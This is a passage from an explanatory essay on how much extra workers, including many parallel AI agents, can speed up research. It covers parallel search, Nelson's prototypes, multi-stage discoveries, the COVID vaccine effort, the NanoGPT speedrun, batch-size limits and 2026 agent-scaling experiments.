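The Costas array search had almost no minimum running time, and its speedup roughly matched the number of processors up to 8,192. The speedup of 290 on 256 processors is probably luck, since the average of 50 runs that vary this much can easily be off by 14%. Speedups on the other two puzzles were far below the number of processors, as the formula predicts when every run takes at least a certain time. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) makes the same point about a related family of programs. The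 proof that speedup is proportional to the number of copies covers only searches with no minimum time and a constant chance of success, though researchers had long expected proportional speedups.

The magic square program sometimes got stuck, which pushed its average running time far above the typical one. Under the distribution that Truchet and colleagues fitted to its running times, two copies would be almost three times as fast as one, because they would rarely both get stuck. Research that can spend years in a dead end may behave the same way, and then the first few extra teams would help more than the simple formula predicts.

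The ceilings in the table are less certain than the measured speedups. Truchet and colleagues used the shortest run they had seen as the delay in their formula, but they pointed out that the program's first random guess could in principle be correct. They had hundreds of runs to work from, whereas nobody can repeat the search for a particular cure 650 times, so any value of d or μ for a real breakthrough is largely a guess.

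### Some breakthrough or a particular one

A hundred workers can also each work on a different problem. With the earlier numbers, they eventually produce a hundred breakthroughs, each taking 10 years on average. The luckiest worker finishes after about 2.08 years and the unluckiest after about 43. The laboratory therefore gets its first breakthrough as soon as it would by putting everyone on one problem, but it can't choose which breakthrough comes first.

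This may explain some of the disagreement about parallel AI labor. A forecaster who expects important discoveries soon after the workforce grows can be right even if the average wait for any particular discovery hasn't changed.

The next table shows what a laboratory gives up by concentrating its workers, assuming each team stays with its problem through the delay and then starts another.

| Arrangement of 100 workers | Average wait for a chosen breakthrough | Breakthroughs per year |
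|---|---|---|
| 100 teams of one | 10 years | 10 |
| 10 teams of ten | 2.8 years | 3.6 |
| One team of a hundred | 2.08 years | 0.48 |

The single large team has the shortest latency, but its throughput is a twentieth of that of the hundred separate workers. The whole loss comes from each two-year delay occupying all hundred people. If the delay runs unattended after the search, the team can start the next search immediately. All three arrangements then produce 12.5 breakthroughs a year, and the large team still has the shortest wait for each. Concentrating workers therefore reduces throughput only when the delays occupy them or when the equipment can handle only a few projects at a time.

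### Workers who share the same approaches

A hundred workers on one problem may follow fewer than a hundred approaches. If they follow only five, and everyone on the same approach succeeds at the same moment, they search only as fast as five workers on separate approaches. The expected wait is then 2 + 8/5 = 3.6 years instead of 2.08.

In practice, twenty people working on the same approach do not duplicate each other so completely, because they can usually divide some of the work or make different choices in carrying it out. The 3.6 years is therefore the pessimistic end of the range. But some overlap is likely. *The simple economics of research portfolios* points out that the possible strategies for solving a scientific problem are often public knowledge. Copies of one AI model might also rate the same strategies highest. To explore more directions, a laboratory would then have to assign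 some copies to strategies they rate as unpromising, which would speed up the search only if those strategies had a real chance of working.

### Nelson's parallel prototypes

In a 1961 paper for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, the economist Richard Nelson examined how many approaches a project should pay for. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reviews Nelson's main example, an air force that wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another 20 months and $50 million. Finishing a poor design takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force can build several different prototypes at once and continue with the best.

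The project takes 40 months if at least one of the n prototypes is good and 70 months if all are poor, which happens with probability 0.6^n. The expected time is therefore 40 + 30 × 0.6^n months.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 months | $90 million |
| 2 | 50.8 months | $88 million |
| 3 | 46.5 months | $91 million |
| 5 | 42.3 months | $104 million |
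| 100 | 40 months | $1,050 million |

A second prototype saves both time and money, because it makes an expensive, poor design less likely. After that, each month saved costs more than the last. Nelson assumed that saving a month was worth $1 million to the air force, which makes three prototypes the best choice. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's research more generally found that the value of extra attempts drops quickly after three or four.

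Cheap AI labor would change that number. If prototypes cost a hundredth as much and everything else in the example stayed the same, the best number would be twelve, and the expected time would fall from 46.5 months to just over 40. Adding more than twelve would save almost no further time. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel approaches most strongly when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Automated research could often meet all of these conditions, but a project would still take at least as long as it takes to finish the chosen design.

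Scherer criticized Nelson for leaving out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the air force tries up to three designs in sequence and stops when it finds a good one, the expected cost falls to $80 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Much of the benefit of parallel prototypes comes from learning the results earlier, and Scherer concluded that parallel prototypes are worth paying for when the finished product is valuable enough to make delay costly.

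Parallel approaches can also help one another. During the Manhattan Project, US authorities initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, and experts changed their minds several times between 1940 and 1943 about which was best. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from using two of them together, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Lenfle argues that managers can combine approaches or add new ones partway through, as well as choose between them. Neither Nelson's example nor the waiting-time formula allows for this, so both may understate what parallel directions can contribute.

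### Breakthroughs that take several stages

Many breakthroughs depend on a series of discoveries. Suppose the eight-year search has four stages that each take one worker two years on average, and nobody can start a stage without the result of the previous one. If a hundred teams share every result immediately, each stage takes a hundredth of the time, and the whole search again takes 8/N years. If the teams never share, each must complete all four stages alone, and the search ends when the fastest team finishes.

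| Number of teams | Search time if they share each result | Search time if they never share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 0.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 100 | 0.08 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.008 years | 0.8 years |

A team that never shares its results has to succeed quickly at four stages in a row, which is why secrecy delays the breakthrough so much. The chance of completing one stage within a short time t, in years, is about t/2, so the chance of four independent successes within t is about (t/2)⁴. The stages must also come in the right order, which is one of 24 possible orders, so the chance of finishing all four is about t⁴/384. With N teams, one has probably finished by the time N × t⁴/384 reaches 1, which happens when t is about 4.4 × N^(−1/4).

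*Extreme first passage times for random walks on networks* (Lawley, 2020) proves a general version of this result. Its examples include the time until the first infected traveler brings a disease to a particular city. When the shortest route has k steps and N is large, the average time for the fastest of N independent searchers is roughly proportional to N^(−1/k). For the four-stage search, the theorem gives an average of 4.0 × N^(−1/4) years, so halving the time takes sixteen times as many teams. This formula is an approximation for large N. For ten teams it gives 2.3 years, while the exact average is 3.1.

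Sharing matters even more when the work has more stages. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, compared researchers who publish every partial result immediately with researchers who keep everything until the end. With n equally able researchers and m equal stages, the first group takes m/n units of time. The second group's time is proportional to m, so extra researchers help little, provided m grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. If the eight-year search has forty stages of about ten weeks each, a hundred teams that never share still need about 5.2 years. *Rare Events and Redundancy in Random Walkers Target Search* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a different model. When walkers reach their target through many moderate steps instead of one large jump, adding walkers shortens the search only logarithmically.

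These figures leave out the time it takes to share results. If teams need a week to write up a result and absorb it before the next stage, the hundred sharing teams spend about seven weeks on the four-stage search instead of four, and about 43 weeks on the forty-stage one. Extra workers cannot remove this delay, although AI workers who can read one another's logs might need minutes instead of a week for each handover. Any minimum time for a stage adds to the minimum total time in the same way.

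Researchers may also have reasons to hide their results. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, two equally able researchers compete on a project with two tasks, the second twice as hard as the first. Each does better by hiding the first result if the reward for the second task is more than four times the reward for the first. Rival AI companies compete for such rewards, but AI workers inside one company need not. A thousandfold increase in AI workers spread across many secretive companies could therefore bring a multi-stage breakthrough forward much less than the same increase inside one company.

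### Searches that learn from each result

Extra workers can test more candidates at once, but they still have to wait for a result before they can use it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model a scientist who uses a prediction tool to rank possible designs, such as candidate drugs, and then tests them. A better tool ranks successful designs higher, which shortens the search without adding workers.

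Suppose exactly one of a hundred candidates works and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time in random order takes about 50 months on average. Testing them all at once takes one month but requires a hundred tests. If a prediction tool narrows the list to ten, testing those in turn takes 5.5 months and 5.5 tests on average. If each test then takes a day instead of a month, the same search averages 5.5 days, which is faster than testing all hundred at once with the month-long test.

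Agrawal and colleagues find that faster tests favor working in sequence, while slow tests favor working in parallel. They expect laboratories to settle into one of these two arrangements, and they think the fast, sequential one may be better for society. A large AI workforce suits slow tests run in parallel, but getting a result still takes at least as long as a single test. The laboratory can shorten that minimum only by making the test itself faster.

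In their basic model, the ranking does not change as results come in. When each result changes what is worth trying next, testing everything at once means that earlier results can't guide later tests, and in some problems no practical number of simultaneous tests can make up for this. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, proved this for a search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface that lies over a D-dimensional space and can have sharp creases. In each round, the searcher chooses a set of points, numbering up to any fixed power of D, and learns the height and slope of the surface at all of them.

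Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, needs only one point per round and gets within ε (epsilon) of the lowest height after about 1/ε² rounds. Bubeck and colleagues proved that for the hardest surfaces, checking an enormous number of points per round doesn't significantly improve on this as long as 1/ε² is below about √D. Arkadi Nemirovski introduced the parallel version of the problem in 1994, and his construction gives the same result when 1/ε² is below about the cube root of D.

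Nemirovski's construction hides a sequence of random directions in the surface. The height at any point is the largest of several numbers, one for each direction, and later directions carry larger penalties. Suppose the searcher has found the first ten directions and checks a million points in the next round. In a space with enough dimensions, any point chosen without knowledge of the remaining directions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to all of them. Because of the penalties, no later direction can then give a larger number than the eleventh. The million points therefore reveal at most the eleventh direction, and the searcher needs another round to find the twelfth.

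In a space with D = 1,000,000 dimensions, √D is 1,000 and the cube root of D is 100. Parallel work starts to help beyond √D rounds. When gradient descent would need 10,000 rounds, a parallel method from 2012 needs about 3,200, so asking a vast number of questions at once gives roughly a threefold speedup. These figures are rough because they leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem applies to surfaces built to be as hard as possible, and real research problems may have structure that lets workers skip rounds. But the theorem does rule out the claim that enough simultaneous attempts can always replace learning in sequence. A method that checked exponentially many points could avoid the theorem's limit, but no workforce could check that many in a space with a million dimensions.

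### Six vaccine candidates in 2020

The dates of the COVID-19 vaccine effort make it possible to distinguish the time saved by pursuing several candidates from the protection this gave against failure. On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to speed up vaccine development. It supported six candidates based on three technologies. In December, regulators authorized two of them, from Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna, for emergency use, and the first Americans received their shots on December 14. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), no previous vaccine had been developed as quickly.

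Moderna was well into developing its vaccine before the program existed. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that scientists settled the vaccine's genetic sequence on January 13, two days after China shared the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later, on March 16.

Much of the later time saving came from overlapping steps within each candidate's development. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, did some animal studies alongside human trials, and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Vaccine companies told GAO that they normally take these steps in sequence partly to avoid spending money on a vaccine that fails. Overlapping the steps reduced the fixed delay d but risked wasting that money. Neither overlapping steps nor testing more candidates could shorten the three or four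 weeks between participants' two doses, or the roughly two months of monitoring that followed before the authorizations.

The other four candidates did not make the first vaccine arrive sooner, since the two leaders would have finished without them. They were mainly insurance against the leaders failing, and might also supply more doses. In May 2020 nobody knew which candidates would succeed. *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* recounts that regulators had said they would accept a vaccine that was only 50% effective. The two leaders turned out to be about 95% effective. By the end of January 2021, two of the six had authorization and one had not started its large final trial. A government that had picked one candidate at random would have had a one-in-three chance of having an authorized vaccine by then.

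Backing several candidates shortens the expected wait, as Nelson's extra prototypes do, because a single pick might turn out to be slow. But the six candidates were not fully independent, since all of them trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six could have failed together.

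## Whether AI capability grows from separable improvements or a sequence

Developers can improve an AI model without any single breakthrough by combining many small improvements, such as cleaner data, a faster training method and better layer design. How much a large workforce speeds this up depends on whether the improvements have to come in order. Suppose a model needs 100 improvements and each takes one worker a month to find. If the improvements are separable, meaning that people can find them in any order, 100 workers finish in a month. If each improvement builds on the last, the work takes more than eight years, however many workers there are.

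Real research probably falls between fully separable and fully sequential, and the longest chain of dependent improvements sets the minimum time. If that chain has ten improvements, the 100 improvements take at least ten months, so the fixed-size speedup over one worker is at most tenfold.

### Testing whether improvements are separable

Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* suggests checking whether each past improvement to an algorithm works without the others. Suppose one change alone makes training 1.5 times as fast and another alone makes it 1.2 times as fast. If both together make it 1.8 times as fast (1.5 × 1.2), they are separable, and two teams could have found them at the same time. If the second change instead does nothing without the first, a team that tried it earlier would have thrown it away, so the two probably had to come in sequence.

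Together, the two changes could also give less than 1.8, because both fix the same problem. Two teams could still find them at the same time, but the combined gain would be smaller than the separate results suggest.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five recent changes in this way. It trained small language models with 16 of the 32 possible combinations, twice each, and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

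| Change | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts: many small networks, only a few of which run for each piece of text | 0.098 |
| Muon: a method for adjusting a model's weights during training | 0.051 |
| Hybrid design: a different kind of memory in place of most attention layers | 0.037 |
| Extra normalization: more rescaling of the signals between layers | 0.019 |
| Attention gate: a control on how much each attention layer passes on | −0.002 |

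The gains mostly added up, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of any that Sengupta trained. But some changes affected how much others helped. The results imply that extra normalization cut loss by about 0.031 in models with experts and by only 0.008 in models without them. Muon cut loss by 0.063 without the hybrid design and by 0.038 with it. These figures assume that groups of three or more changes have no additional joint effects, and 16 combinations are too few to check this.

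The attention gate cut loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the basic model, but it made no difference on average across the combinations. A team working only on the gate would have reported a useful gain that often disappeared once other teams' changes were in place.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found much more overlap among improvements made between 2012 and 2023. These included the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the combined changes would reduce the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

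Both experiments suggest that known improvements rarely need one another to work, which favors the scaled view. They also suggest that the combined gain from a thousand teams working separately would be less than the sum of the gains they reported. But both studies tested finished techniques, and each technique can contain a sequence of its own. Sengupta's hybrid design, for example, bundles a new memory mechanism with several related design choices. Testing finished techniques also doesn't show whether anyone could have thought of the later ones without seeing the earlier ones.

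### The record of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest Trammell suggests studying, has a public history of improvements. Since May 2024, participants have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change the model's design, the training method and the software. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

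In April 2026 METR used an AI coding tool to classify the records by where their main ideas came from.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total. METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. Muon, which a contributor invented for the third record, counts as a breakthrough because developers of much larger models later adopted it. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The official history credits AI agents and their human partners with four of the 77 records.

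Most of the speedup therefore came from ideas that other people had developed for other models, independently of the speedrun, which is consistent with separable improvements. However, the history doesn't show how many earlier steps those people needed, and METR did not test whether each later record would have worked on the original code.

The descriptions of the records give a partial answer. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists nine improvements that cut training time from 45 minutes to 7.8. Two of them plainly had to follow Muon, since one refined it and the other divided its work among the chips. Together these two made training 1.3 times as fast, while all nine made it 5.8 times as fast. The other improvements include a newer version of the PyTorch software, less precise arithmetic and extra connections between layers, and their descriptions don't tie them to an earlier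 record.

Later records show a similar pattern. The record time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account, attributes the drop to 16 kinds of change, none of which saved more than about four seconds. Several again improved Muon or the way chips shared its work, while others changed how the model reads documents or loads data. These descriptions suggest that the chains of dependent improvements are short and have many branches, because different people could refine the same invention at the same time. But the descriptions could easily miss less obvious dependencies, such as a setting that helps only after an earlier change.

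### What another 1% costs

METR estimated in July 2026 how much work the records had taken. Two leading contributors reported spending about 140 hours on six records, which together improved the time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' reports. The adjusted estimates imply that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labor, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before the nineteenth record, a 1% improvement cost only about $200.

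Returns therefore diminished, but mostly in one drop. Early contributors could borrow techniques, and METR did not count the work other researchers had put into developing them. After the drop, the effort needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising and doubted that it would hold over a wider range. Each 1% improvement still saved less time as runs got shorter, from 27 seconds on the original run to less than a second on the current one.

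A steady cost could mean that contributors are drawing on a large stock of independent ideas, which more people could use up sooner. It could also mean that each improvement creates opportunities for new ones, so some of the later ideas depended on earlier ones. The $2,500 figure is consistent with both explanations. It implies that halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours of work, but not that 1,100 people could do it in an hour.

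The contest's dates are no more informative, because they mostly reflect when contributors had time to work on it. METR estimated the total effort at about 1,650 hours, less than one person's full-time working year, spread over almost two years. A better guide would be the longest chain of records in which each depends on the one before. The 82 records up to April 2026 took about 20 hours each on average, so a chain of five would take about 100 hours. If nobody could divide the work on a single record, an unlimited workforce would be at most about 16 times as fast as one person.

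But people can divide some of the work on a single record. One contributor spent about 28 hours on a record that improved the time by 3.1%. He tried around 30 ideas, found one that worked, and spent about eight of the 28 hours tuning it. Thirty workers could have tried all the ideas at once, reducing the other 20 hours to about 40 minutes. If nobody could divide the tuning, the record would have taken just under nine hours, roughly a third of the original time.

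*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further than Soares and argues that insight is fundamentally serial, although developers can run tuning and scaling experiments in parallel. The speedrun gives some reason to doubt so strict a division. Both contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a group can work through failures faster than one person can. The contributor who listed the 16 changes recommends trying many ideas over trying to pick good ones, but also says that the most useful learning comes from working out why an idea failed, and each round of that learning has to wait for a result.

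### What a small contest leaves out

The speedrun model has about 124 million parameters, and a run now takes less than two minutes. Frontier models are thousands of times as large, and some tricks that save a second in the contest may not help them. The contest rewards reaching a level of performance fixed in advance faster, so it cannot show how developers find new capabilities, decide what to train for or collect better data. Its history also leaves out failed attempts. Because every record had to beat the one before, a change that worked on the original code but not on the latest version would never appear.

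Most of the efficiency gains at the frontier may come from a few large changes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of the largest models. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and all the smaller changes they counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling equally, the two large changes account for 88% of the gain.

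If that is right, progress at the frontier has depended less on accumulating small gains than the speedrun suggests. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. When they varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM trends by a quarter, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain in these checks, so their importance is less uncertain than the size of the gain.

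Two large changes also need not form a sequence. In principle, separate groups could have developed the transformer and the better balance of data at the same time. But both became more valuable as models grew, so even a large workforce would have needed large runs to learn their full value.

### Waiting for machines

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), an early analysis of whether a crash program could build human-level AI, argued that slow feedback limits how far money can speed up such a project. Training runs are the clearest example of slow feedback in AI research, since extra chips do not remove the serial steps that Trammell describes.

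Laboratories have mostly used additional chips to train larger models, and training runs have still become longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the original transformer trained on 8 chips for 12 hours, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 16,000 chips for around two months. The number of chips grew 2,000-fold and the running time 120-fold. A laboratory that needs the result of one two-month run before designing the next can complete only six runs a year, no matter how many researchers it has.

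Experiments also compete for the same chips. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and a convincing test of an idea needs 1,000 of them for a week. The laboratory can test ten ideas a week, whether it has a hundred researchers or a hundred thousand. The larger staff might choose better ideas to test, but most of their ideas would still go untested. If a test needs only ten chips for a week, the laboratory can test a thousand ideas a week, and extra researchers become much more useful.

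Much therefore depends on whether small, quick experiments can replace large ones. The speedrun provides the best evidence that they can. The two contributors METR interviewed each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, mostly working on one chip at a time, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Muon came from these small experiments and later helped train far larger models. METR also expects that some frontier work takes few resources to check, including improvements to how models run after training.

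Gundlach and colleagues add some support. They compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017. The gap between the two hardly changed with scale, so a small test of such improvements would predict their value in a larger model reasonably well. All their final experiments together took three days on eight older chips, but they were enough to show that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do. By testing an idea at several small sizes, researchers can sometimes tell that it will matter more at a large one.

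This method has also failed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used a range of models to work out how developers should divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Their rule allotted too little to data, partly because they had drawn it from small models. The mistake had little effect at the sizes they tested but mattered more at larger scales, and it was not corrected until 2022. Adding researchers to repeat the small experiments in the same way would not have revealed the problem, however many were added.

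METR similarly warns that developers may not know how well a new training method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. Ord argues more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that some cycles of improvement, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that surrounds it, are very short but cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He expects these cycles to run out of gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

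Small experiments thus seem able to find and filter many ideas, which makes a large workforce useful, but they can't always replace the final test at full size. How often a research program needs that test is unknown. If it needs one after every improvement, the fixed view applies even to otherwise separable improvements. If it can combine a thousand improvements that passed small tests and check them in one large run, waiting for full-size tests matters far less. Sengupta's results, which cover only a small size, suggest that such a combination would mostly work, with some gains lost to overlap.

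### A measured example from large-batch training

Training a model involves the same trade-off between parallel and sequential work, and researchers have measured it precisely. A model learns in steps, and in each step chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust the model's weights. Many chips can share a batch, but the next step has to start from the adjusted weights. A larger batch gives a more reliable adjustment, so the model needs fewer steps. Once the adjustment is reliable, adding text to the batch hardly helps.

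In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off with an equation:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the number of training examples it processes along the way. Smin is the smallest number of steps that could reach that level with an unlimited batch size. Emin is the smallest number of examples that could reach it with an unlimited number of steps. The critical batch size, Bcrit, is Emin/Smin. Since E equals the batch size B times S, the equation becomes

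S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law. Smin is the indivisible part of the job, and the rest is inversely proportional to the batch size. The table assumes that every step takes the same time and that the number of chips grows with the batch size.

| Batch size | Chips | Steps | Examples processed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of critical | 1 | 101 × Smin | 1.01 × Emin | 1 |
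| 10% of critical | 10 | 11 × Smin | 1.1 × Emin | 9.2 |
| Critical | 100 | 2 × Smin | 2 × Emin | 51 |
| 10 times critical | 1,000 | 1.1 × Smin | 11 × Emin | 92 |
| 100 times critical | 10,000 | 1.01 × Smin | 101 × Emin | 100 |

The first hundredfold increase in chips makes the run 51 times as fast. The next only doubles the speed and uses about 50 times as much data. If a two-month run already uses the critical batch size, doubling the chips and the batch shortens it to a month and a half. No number of chips can bring it below one month.

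Larger runs can use larger batches. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows as a power of D, the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It cites an earlier fit for a model with 302 million parameters:

Bcrit = 22.91 × D^0.47

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used this formula to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, staying at least 20% below the limit. Model size seems to matter much less than data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that the number of steps needed at each batch size changes with the amount of data but hardly changes with model size.

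For a run on a billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of about 390,000 tokens, so the run takes about 2,600 steps. Extrapolating the formula to a trillion tokens gives a batch of 10 million tokens and 100,000 steps. The larger run can efficiently use 26 times as many chips but still needs 39 times as many steps. This contradicts both Gustafson's assumption that the serial part stays fixed as the job grows and Amdahl's assumption of a fixed limit on useful workers. If research done in rounds behaves similarly, a larger program could use more workers in each round and still take longer to finish.

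The limit can also move during a single run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises during training, so a run can start with small batches and use more chips later. One speedrun record cut the time by 2% by changing the batch size in three phases. The contributor spent about 40 hours on it, much of that reading research on critical batch size.

Chips also need time to exchange data, which the equation ignores. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated that with the technology of the time, chips would spend more of their time waiting for data in runs above 10^28 calculations. Above 10^31, the delays would prevent a run from finishing within their assumed limit of three months. They concluded that going further would require training methods that work with much larger batches, and models with fewer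 but wider layers, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. Such methods would be parallelization technology in Trammell's sense.

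## Experiments with growing numbers of AI agents

In 2026 several research groups gave the same task to different numbers of AI agents, which tests parallel AI labor more directly than studying the history of human research does. The results are hard to compare because some groups measured how long the agents took to reach a fixed target, some measured the best result within a time limit, and some counted completed experiments.

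Only the time agents take to reach a target measures latency directly. Completing eight times as many experiments a day raises throughput, but a discovery that needs a long sequence of experiments might take as long as before. A higher score at a deadline also doesn't show how much time the extra agents saved. If eight agents score 76 after three days and one agent scores 63, the single agent might have reached 76 on the fourth day or never.

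### Time to reach a target

The most direct test, *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), gave each AI coding agent a real two-armed robot. The agents wrote and tested control programs, copied methods that worked for other agents, and continued until the robots succeeded almost every time. Increasing the number of agents and robots from one of each to eight cut the time to master pushing a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two. For inserting pins into small holes, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

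Eight times as many workers therefore finished only a little more than twice as fast. In the larger groups, agents spent more of their time summarizing what the others had done, and each robot was in use for a smaller share of the time. The tokens needed to reach the target also rose much faster than the time fell.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference in a study of simulated robots. Four agents working together took 4.9 hours to write a program for making toast, while one agent took 13.7 hours. But the four agents shared 32 practice attempts and the single agent had 48, so the time per attempt fell only from 17 minutes to nine. The four agents' program also scored 92% in new scenes and the single agent's scored 63%, so the two runs did not end at the same level of performance.

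Another pair of runs in the same study is easier to compare because both had 32 attempts and scored about 66%. One agent took 14.2 hours and two agents took 9.2 hours, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of group sizes. In its system, an AI "Advisor" reviews the results so far and assigns experiments to workers. The task was to rewrite a small program to run in fewer cycles on a simulated chip. Each group could use a billion tokens in total, however many workers it had.

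| Workers | Time to use the budget | Final result (fewer cycles is better) | Speedup | Implied serial fraction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 hours | 1,109 | | |
| 3 | 39.0 hours | 1,112 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 7 | 18.3 hours | 1,113 | 5.4 | 5% |
| 15 | 14.8 hours | 1,107 | 6.6 | 9% |

The last column comes from solving Amdahl's formula for s:

s = (1/speedup − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

With s at 9%, no number of workers could finish the same job more than 11 times as fast as one. The final results are so close that these are nearly the times each group took to reach a common target, although a group may have reached its best result before it used up its tokens.

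Larger groups made less progress per token early in their runs. After a quarter of the token budget, the 15 workers had reached 1,325 cycles and the single worker had reached 1,151 (fewer is better). But the 15 workers took 4.3 hours to use that quarter and the single worker took 27.5, and the larger group finished its whole run before the single worker had used a quarter of its budget.

The same formula gives a serial fraction of about 31% for pushing the block, at most 37% for inserting pins, and 30% for the pair of toast-making runs. At those fractions, adding agents to a task of fixed size would speed it up by a factor of around three at most. As at Sandia, the fractions include time lost to coordination, so they could change as groups get larger or better organized.

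Zhang and colleagues also tried four large software projects, where 15 workers cut the average time from 62.1 hours to 8.5, but the quality of the results was erratic. On a project to rewrite software in another programming language, the score was 14.8 with one worker, 45.2 with three, 18.1 with seven and 38.1 with 15. Each group had only one run, so those scores may mostly reflect luck. Because the results differed in quality, the time saved does not measure how much faster more workers reach the same result.

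Even a single agent can do some of its work in parallel. In *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026), an agent could make several web searches or page requests at once while answering hard research questions. It needed an average of 46 turns with one request per turn, 24 with three, and 15 with eight. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 68%. Making three requests at a time cut the average time per question from 1,523 seconds to 904. Making eight times as many requests per turn removed only two thirds of the turns, probably because an agent often has to read one page before it can choose its next search.

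### Experiments completed

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) measured how quickly a team of AI agents completes experiments as it gets more chips. The agents tried to improve the training of nanochat, a small language model, and each experiment included a five-minute training run. With one chip, the team completed an experiment every 9.7 minutes on average. The average fell to 6.4 minutes with two chips and 4.4 minutes with four, a speedup of 2.18 over one chip.

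By Amdahl's formula, a speedup of 2.18 on four chips implies a serial fraction of (1/2.18 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4), or about 28%. The result for two chips implies 32%, which is reasonably consistent. At 28%, about 2.7 minutes of every experiment could not be divided among chips, and the speedup could never exceed 3.6.

This ceiling applies to one piece of software, not to research in general. Gao and colleagues attribute the lost time to chips sitting idle while agents reason and handle files. They expect that starting the next queued experiment whenever a chip is free would recover some of that time. Agents that reason faster would also reduce the loss.

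The 2.18 figure is also a gain in throughput, not latency. If each experiment depended on the result of the previous one, three of the four chips would be idle.

### Trading workers for hours

A system from Meta comes closer to using every chip. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, report that eight workers, each with its own chip, complete about eight times as many experiments as one. The workers attempt past machine learning competitions. A coordinator keeps a shared collection of solutions and gives each free worker one solution to improve or two to combine.

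The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the system beat in 30 competitions.

| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

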